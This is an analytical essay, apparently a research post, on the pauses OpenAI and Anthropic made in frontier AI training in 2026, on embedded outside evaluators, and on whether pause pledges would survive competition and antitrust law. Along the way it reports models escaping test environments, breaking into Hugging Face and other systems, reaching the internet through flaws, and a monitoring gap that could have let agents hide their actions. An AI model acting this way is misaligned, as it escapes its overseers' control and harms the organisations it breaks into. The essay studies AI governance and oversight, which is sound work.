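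Microsoft's restraint on face recognition has lasted partly because Congress has not acted. But a developer that offers to slow down once its rivals agree, or once a law binds them all, can keep developing AI at its current pace until then.

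## What happened when AI developers did pause in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for a law or for their rivals. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August and for 11 days in September. In November Anthropic said it had put off pretraining its next model until January. These were active pauses, so they are some evidence of what the two companies would give up.

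The earliest case concerned a finished model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version in March. The public got no model of the same class until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Several later pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Others concerned inference, which means running a trained model. The table shows the status of the pauses on 30 November 2026.

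| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Planned length | Actual length | Who outside could check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring to June | General release of Mythos-class models | Sales of other models | Risk of misuse | Open-ended | At least two months | Anyone |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Safer research systems | Not announced beforehand | Two weeks | Nobody named |
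| OpenAI, until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | More evidence that models behave as intended | Open-ended | At least ten days | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber tests | Other training | Better alignment and security | Unclear | Several weeks | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal inference for frontier models | Customer products, apparently | A model reached the internet | Until safeguards improved | 11 days | Nobody named |
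| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | Unclear | Anyone |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Work on existing models | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks | Still running | METR, possibly |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Models already on sale | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until Anthropic detects misuse better | Still running | Anyone |
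| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to help build successors | Safety research | Time to study the model | 14 days per model | Not yet known | METR, possibly |

The table leaves out Meta because the dates of its delay are unclear. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

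### OpenAI's two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

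The two-week pause was in addition to this and covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems, probe them for weaknesses and monitor more of its models' activity. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart of that run to 28 August.

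OpenAI kept developing AI during the pause. It did not mention any halt to pretraining, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. A company with many projects can stop one and move people and computers to the others, so the pause probably set OpenAI back by less than two weeks overall. But the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and one lasting burden is its new monitoring, which uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it covers.

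OpenAI's monitoring includes a small pause rule. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is far more specific than any of the companies' public pause pledges, though only OpenAI can see whether its staff follow it.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. It had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is plausible for the hold on the largest run, which OpenAI linked to evidence about how its models behaved, but the halt to inference immediately after the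 breach was clearly a response to it.

### The September pause has ended

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models and resumed both "11 days" later, on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public apparently learned of this only on 23 October, the date The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives for the announcement. Outsiders could therefore have believed that OpenAI was still paused for 22 days after it had restarted.

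During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws before resuming training and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The pause probably did improve security, since a company that paused only for show would have had little reason to look for such embarrassing results, let alone publish them.

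Outsiders had not confirmed how much it had improved. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

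Training restarted, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October but halted the rollout on 28 September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting the rollout may have cost OpenAI more revenue than the 11 days without training, because the model was nearly ready to sell.

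### Anthropic puts off its next model

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises a type of task, so a developer can close the riskiest ones and keep training in the rest.

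The November delay was different, at least by Amodei's account. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. "This delay was not due to any safety or security incidents", he wrote, as reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Over the preceding weekend, people in the industry had passed on rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. These rumours are poor evidence against Amodei's account, since the company has not confirmed them and some experts think they were overblown, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

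Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, to safety and security work. In the preceding months it had already moved dozens of other technical employees to this work indefinitely, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The staff changes may prove the larger sacrifice, because not everyone who moved indefinitely will return when pretraining starts.

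Anthropic is also holding back finished products. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the resulting setbacks, both in selling models and in using them internally, "costly delays".

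The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If a developer trained four such models a year, Anthropic's rule would keep the newest one out of this research for 56 days a year. Under a 90-day rule, that would rise to 360 days, so the developer would nearly always be working with an older model.

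### Did a written pledge require any of these pauses?

OpenAI's halts in August and September and Anthropic's suspension of training environments all followed incidents. The companies held back Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model before any of those models had caused known harm outside the companies, but the distinction is not very sharp. By November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Anthropic therefore had plenty of recent warnings when it decided to hold back its next model, even if no single one prompted the decision.

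None of the pauses clearly resulted from a written pledge. The Astra pause comes closest, because OpenAI had promised in 2023 to stop developing any model that remained a critical risk despite safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capability. It then kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, while others that already met the new standard went ahead.

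This resembles what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve. However, OpenAI did not say that the framework obliged it to stop, and it said its new approach "extends beyond" the framework. It also acted while the finding was still preliminary. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later with the most powerful cyber tools restricted, according to Axios and AFP. The 2023 pledge would have allowed this if the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, but OpenAI itself decided whether they had.

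Anthropic had even less of an obligation to pause. The policy it rewrote in February allowed it to keep training in November, and Amodei described the delay as voluntary. An estimate of how often AI developers keep their pause pledges can therefore include at most one tested case from 2026, and that case is ambiguous.

### What the companies released meanwhile

Rivals kept working during this period. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, according to Reuters. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".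 Google does not seem to have announced a pause, although in September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May.

The Gemini releases were not a response to Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced the delay 12 days after the last of them came out, and Google must have begun work on those models long before. A rival would probably need months to take advantage of the delay, so it is too early to tell whether any has.

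The companies that paused kept selling too. OpenAI began to release Astra 16 days after announcing its August measures. Scripps News reported that Anthropic kept releasing models, including updates to Mythos and Fable, in the months before its November announcement. These releases made the pauses easier to afford, because a developer that has just launched a leading model can delay the next one for a few weeks while customers pay for the current one. A developer with an ageing product would lose more.

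### How much did Anthropic give up in November?

If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial" would use up nearly half of its lead. It would use up a smaller share of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he put six to 12 months behind. METR's findings support his description of the delay. According to WPXI, METR estimated in a report published some weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025.

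These calculations assume that starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks late. Anthropic might recover some of the time if it has more chips in January or uses the extra weeks to improve its training methods. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time and computing power on their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, it would have given up very little.

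Critics also object that outsiders never saw the original schedule and may not see the restart. Amodei gave only the months, November and January, without exact dates. A delay from 30 November to 1 January would last less than five weeks, and one from 1 November to 31 January would last 13, so "at least six weeks" is consistent with the months he gave but doesn't follow from them. At most four weeks of the delay could have passed when he announced it.

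Another complaint is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors, in the prospectus it prepared before its stock market debut on 19 November. If this was the same delay, part of the November announcement was not new. But the earlier disclosure would also make the delay more believable, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus.

There are other reasons to think the delay is real. Another commenter argued that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. The company has just moved more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models, so many employees must know roughly what those teams are doing. People whose opinion Anthropic cares about had also criticised it. Nolan reported that, days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. The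 criticism gave the company a motive to exaggerate a delay, but also a strong reason to avoid being caught faking one. Anthropic probably did postpone pretraining, but outsiders can't yet tell how much progress it gave up.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Amodei had suggested a way to settle such disputes in his September essay, which laid out a three-step plan. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon made the same promise.

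In November Amodei went further and proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, independent testing and a limit on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching progress in safety. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI start-up, who objected that Amodei had not said how to keep the officials with these powers in check, and that large developers could afford lawyers to shape the rules.

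On 15 October, Anthropic announced the first results of its own promise in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

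Most evaluators get less than this. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

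Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Experts also worry that evaluators may not be independent, since the companies choose them.

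Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticised Anthropic's February rewrite, complained on his blog, thezvi, that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought the laboratories were doing good things but had intellectual property to protect. METR's access excluded model architecture, which many Anthropic engineers must be able to see, and this supports his complaint. The access is still worth something, because METR used internal data and staff interviews to find that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier. A company calling for the industry to slow down might have preferred not to see that published.

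METR is also the outside body best placed to check the November delay. Risk assessment teams need to know when a new model is coming, so evaluators with similar access could probably find out when Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining and when it did. They could report this as a finding about the company's practices. But Anthropic considers this kind of training information sensitive, so the dates or computing figures that readers would need to judge for themselves might be redacted.

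### Pausing without losing the lead

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will stop valuable work for a few weeks to fix a problem. That counts against the common industry claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to pause alone. But these training pauses were shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American developers, so a company that was ahead could pause for that long and probably keep its lead.

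Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explained why Anthropic might go no further. Suppose its leaders believe that powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. They would then have reason not to stop alone, but a short pause could still be worthwhile if six weeks of safety work raised the 80 per cent to 82 and Anthropic kept its lead. If the pause also carried a one in five chance that a rival would get ahead, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall to 77.6 per cent (0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 60), and Anthropic would do better to continue. These figures are illustrative, and leaders could also reach this conclusion by overestimating how careful their own company is.

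Neither company has yet faced a problem that it could not fix, or say it had fixed, within weeks. No outside body has told either company to stay paused when it wanted to resume. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its delay will be a modest test. An extension would hurt the company, so it would be evidence of Anthropic's commitment to pausing. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set in November and whether METR agrees that the company has met it.

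## Would a conditional pause pledge be honoured under competition?

AI developers paused for weeks at a time in 2026, though no written pledge clearly required them to. No developer is yet known to have stopped for many months to keep a promise while its rivals carried on. A forecast of whether one would has to draw on developers' incentives and what happened to older promises in other industries.

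### When waiting costs more than breaking the promise

A company has reason to keep a pause for as long as it expects to lose more by breaking its promise than by waiting. Each month of waiting costs it revenue and some of its lead. If it restarts early, customers may leave, employees may resign and somebody may sue, but only if people find out. A developer that fears its own product also has to count the harm it thinks the pause prevents. It should keep the pause if:

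chance of discovery × penalties + harm prevented > monthly cost of waiting × months still to wait

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that waiting costs a developer $2 billion a month: $0.4 billion because its new model goes on sale later, and $1.6 billion because rivals take customers and catch up. If it restarts early, there is an even chance that people find out, which would cost it $8 billion, so the expected penalty is $4 billion. It also values the harm that the pause prevents at $2 billion, which brings the total cost of breaking the promise to $6 billion. Waiting costs that much after three months, so the developer would keep a promise to pause for six weeks, which costs $3 billion, but not for 12 months, which costs $24 billion.

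Now suppose every rival agrees to stop for the same 12 months. Rivals can no longer catch up, so the delay costs the developer only $0.4 billion a month, or $4.8 billion in all. The pause also prevents more harm, say $6 billion, because nobody else will build the dangerous model instead. But each developer now has a reason to restart secretly, because doing so would gain it a head start worth $1.6 billion a month until its rivals notice and restart too.

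If an auditor is certain to expose the developer within two months, the head start is worth $3.2 billion, so keeping the pause costs $8 billion in total. If nobody would notice during the year, the head start is worth $19.2 billion and keeping the pause costs $24 billion, the same as pausing alone.

| Invented case | Cost of keeping the pause | Cost of breaking it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, alone | $3 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
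| 12 months, alone | $24 billion | $6 billion | No |
| 12 months with rivals, breach exposed within two months | $8 billion | $14 billion | Yes |
| 12 months with rivals, breach unnoticed during the year | $24 billion | $10 billion | No |

Rivals' promises therefore help much more when they can check on one another. Three Berkeley professors argue similarly in Mint that countries that agree to pause are playing a repeated game, and that with adequate monitoring, they can lose more if the agreement collapses than they would immediately gain by cheating.

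In the example, every month of the pause costs the same, which is unlikely. A developer with a new model on sale loses little in the first few weeks and much more once a rival overtakes it. Having a fixed end date matters too. A company nine months into a 12-month pause has only three more months of losses ahead, so it should finish. But most AI pause pledges run until protections are ready, and a company that does not know when that will be cannot tell whether it is nearly done.

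A real pause may also set a developer back less than it appears to, because the developer can still use its chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let companies that stop training use their computing power to serve customers or do safety research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing during Anthropic's November pause and would make up for some of the delay.

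Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the article. Investors did not seem to mind the pause, but the rise is weak evidence about its cost. Tech Trenches pointed out that the shares joined a major index the same day, which obliged index funds to buy them. Investors had also known about a delay since October. The same UA.News article identifies an extension beyond January as the main risk for investors, which fits the idea that the cost rises with time.

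### How frontier AI differs from the older cases

In the table, "lower" means the feature makes an AI developer less likely to keep its promise than the companies in the older record were.

| Feature | Older moratoria | Frontier AI | Effect on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at stake | From nothing to most of the business | Most of the business, though current models stay on sale | Lower |
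| Speed at which a lead is lost | Usually slow | A few months | Lower, especially for long pauses |
| Visibility of a breach | High in shops, low in cloud services | High for a release, low for training | Lower for training, little change for releases |
| Ambiguity of the trigger | Usually no trigger | Test results that the company interprets | Lower |
| Investors and compute contracts | Few comparable commitments | Very large commitments, some lasting years | Somewhat lower |
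| Government pressure | Often weak, but decisive in the soy case | Strong, in both directions | Unclear |
| Company's own stake in avoiding disaster | Mostly reputation and lawsuits | Some staff fear that AI could kill everyone | Higher |

Revenue is probably the most important difference. Tobacco brought in about 1.4 per cent of CVS's revenue and CFCs about 2 per cent of DuPont's, but an AI developer that stops building better models puts most of its future business at risk.

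A lead also disappears faster in AI, though foreign rivals may be less of a threat than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely, for instance by training on the output of American models or copying methods that American developers have proven. If the whole American industry slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. But this would do little to protect a company that pauses alone, because its Chinese competitors could still follow other American developers.

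The trigger for OpenAI's pledge has already caused one dispute. In July 2026, several outside experts thought that the break-in at Hugging Face might have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had not said whether it agreed. Amazon's 2020 moratorium began at once, so it had no trigger to dispute.

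Investors and suppliers have bet heavily on further progress. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, and concludes that capital "will not let the companies slow down". That seems too strong, because the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips, and it can earn money from them without training a new model. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", so shareholders would find it harder to claim that a pause had surprised them. But if a pause lasted a year or more, an ageing model might not bring in enough to pay for the contracts.

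Government pressure could lead a developer to keep a pause pledge or to break it. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays show that the American government will sometimes hold a model back, but they were compulsory, so they are not evidence of voluntary restraint. The government also has reasons to keep development going. Axios estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. Officials also worry about China, and the defence secretary had already pressed Anthropic to relax its limits on military use.

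Only the last row of the table clearly favours AI developers. Some people who build AI models think their work might end civilisation, whereas Smith & Wesson's managers did not think that about their pistols. That fear might outweigh the other differences during a short pause, but the gun promises are probably the best starting point for judging a long one, because they are the clearest cases of companies holding back profitable products that customers could buy elsewhere. Three of the four promises lasted a year, but only one lasted 18 months.

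### Three ways for a pledge to fail

A developer can avoid a pause without refusing to stop. It can revise the pledge beforehand, deny that the trigger has occurred, or stop and then restart too soon. The chance that it honours the pledge is therefore the product of the probabilities that it does not do each of these things, given that it has not done the earlier ones.

Google DeepMind made its pledge easier to escape after about nine months, OpenAI after about 16 and Anthropic after 20 at most. If a trigger had occurred one year after each pledge, two of the three would still have been in their original form. After two years, none would. Since nobody knows when a trigger will occur, 20 to 60 per cent seems a reasonable range for the chance that a pledge will still be in its original form when one does.

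The evidence is mixed on whether a company would accept that the trigger had occurred. DuPont argued about this for nearly 13 years. OpenAI readily accepted that Astra was at the Critical level, but it had little to lose, because it began releasing the model two days later. A company that expected the admission to delay it by a year would look much harder for reasons to doubt its tests. The estimate used here for the chance that a company would accept the trigger is 40 to 80 per cent.

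The chance that the pause lasts as promised depends on how long the protections take. OpenAI's pauses in August and September support a high probability for a six-week pause, although the company itself decided when to end them. Nobody has tried a 12-month pause in AI. The gun promises suggest a probability of up to 75 per cent, but an AI developer loses its lead faster than the companies that made those promises and can hide a breach more easily.

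| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge survives unrevised until needed | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Company accepts that the trigger has been met | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Pause lasts as promised, if six weeks | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Pause lasts as promised, if 12 months | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **All three steps, six weeks** | **6%** | **22%** | **46%** |
| **All three steps, 12 months** | **2%** | **12%** | **34%** |

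These percentages are rough judgements meant to show how the steps combine. The extreme results are less likely than the central ones, because a developer would have to be at the bottom or the top of the range at every step.

The estimates depend most on the first step, whether a pledge survives unrevised. If the chance of that rose from 40 to 90 per cent, the central estimate for a six-week pause would rise from 22 to 49 per cent. Raising the second step to 90 per cent would bring it to only 32 per cent. For a 12-month pause, the central estimate of 12 per cent would rise to 27 per cent if the first step were raised to 90 per cent, 18 per cent if the second were, and 22 per cent if the third were.

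This forecast applies to pledges such as Anthropic's from 2023, which had no ordinary competitor clause. It is not an estimate of the chance that a developer will pause at all. Anthropic had already rewritten its pledge when it delayed pretraining in November, so a pause happened even though the pledge had failed at the first step.

### Would fear of their own product make developers stop?

One objection to using the older record is that AI developers fear what they are building. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. OpenAI wrote in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

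The developers also say that their caution has already put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. That is a much larger sacrifice than Monsanto or Microsoft made.

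Fear of a disaster can change the result of the invented example. The developer that pauses alone for 12 months would keep its promise if it valued the harm prevented at more than $20 billion instead of $2 billion. That does not require extreme beliefs, because a 3 per cent chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster is worth $30 billion.

As Anthropic argued when it rewrote its pledge, one company's pause may reduce the danger very little if its rivals carry on. A developer worried about the danger may even speed up if it thinks its rivals are more reckless.

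Leaders who fear AI may also believe that they can soon make it safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reads Amodei as suggesting that the right choices could make the risk very small without much international coordination. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk this far would take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A chief executive who expects to solve the problem within a few months has good reason to pause for that long, but not for years.

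Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an authority to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI and Anthropic have now used their authority to stop, so relying on the older record alone would probably lead us to underestimate the likelihood of short pauses. That record is less misleading about long pauses.

### Was past restraint too cheap to be a guide?

The older record may also overstate how reliably companies keep their promises. Most of the companies that kept theirs for years gave up very little, so the overall five-year survival rate of 77 per cent may mostly reflect promises that were easy to keep. The rate for the four gun promises was 25 per cent.

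There are two replies. First, gun owners punished Smith & Wesson because they objected to restraint itself. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers to a better model, but nobody seems to have organised a boycott of OpenAI or Anthropic for being too careful. Second, five years is too long a period for assessing a six-week pause. Judged by what the companies did, every promise in the count, including those about guns, lasted at least eight months.

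The complaint is still largely right about pauses of a year or more. S.C. Johnson and CVS did give up real business and stuck to their decisions, but both kept most of their other products. An AI developer has much less other business to rely on.

### A shared auditor

The shared auditor in *Coordinated Pausing* would address all three steps, and the paper finds this version of its scheme particularly promising. Every developer would sign a contract with the same auditor. If any model failed the auditor's tests, the developers would halt work on similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and stop publishing related research. They could resume only with the auditor's permission.

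A contract would make the pledge harder to revise. The auditor would decide when the pause began and ended, and would make a breach easier to detect, which is what made the 12-month pause workable in the invented example. By 2026 parts of this arrangement existed. METR, which the paper described under its earlier name, ARC Evals, as the only plausible shared auditor, had staff inside Anthropic. According to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

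The scheme also gives developers new ways to cheat. A leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back. If different developers used different auditors, one that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up. Developers could train models to pass the tests, or submit one version for testing and release another. They could also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests secret tests and whistleblower protection, but says enforcement will probably need legal powers as well. When a company breaks a contract, courts often order it only to pay compensation, so a developer might pay and continue development.

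Developers would also need a common measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI has proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people that would be raised as safety methods improve. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare.

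### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly as a limit on output. If it did, a safety justification probably would not make the agreement legal.

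In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of professional engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Holland & Knight suggests that developers would face less legal risk if they invested in safety research together but each set its own timetable. Separate timetables would remove much of the benefit, because the point of a joint pause is that each developer knows its rivals will stop too.

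*Coordinated Pausing* suggests that developers could each promise separately to pause and let the auditor pass on the warnings, so that they never discuss their plans with each other. This would help but might not be enough, because courts can find a single illegal agreement behind separate contracts if the companies signed them on the understanding that their competitors would too.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim may fail, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action could deter companies from cooperating.

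Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, but by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought an exemption and new regulation at once (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

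Critics have reason to be suspicious of a joint pause. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories because each more capable model costs more to build. If so, a joint pause could raise their profits while customers waited longer for better products, which antitrust law exists to prevent. But the laboratories are also more likely to keep to a pause that costs them all little.

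Some officials think developers don't need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. An agreement to stop development is different from a discussion of safety, however. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that this statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

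In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, for instance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that the agencies lack the expertise and that others could then ask for exceptions for other social goals. A review letter is probably the quickest way to test a specific pausing scheme, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so developers might still want Congress to act.

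### What a law would change

A law that required each developer to pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. They could not revise the trigger by themselves, and a regulator could decide when it had occurred. The AI Futures Project sets out four forms that such a law could take in the United States, all of which would rely on outside auditors or assessors:

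- a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, most of which the company would have to publish
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, in AI research
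- a limit on the risk that each company may create, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group considers the last option the best in principle, though it concedes that the limit in its example is "enormously high". That option is also the easiest to abuse, because a government could use a subjective assessment of risk to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule about computing power would apply to all frontier developers equally. Anthropic would have reason to worry about such abuse, given its dispute with the defence secretary.

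A pause law could come too late or go unenforced. Congress has not passed the face recognition law that Microsoft was waiting for, and nobody enforced Smith & Wesson's agreement once the federal government lost interest.

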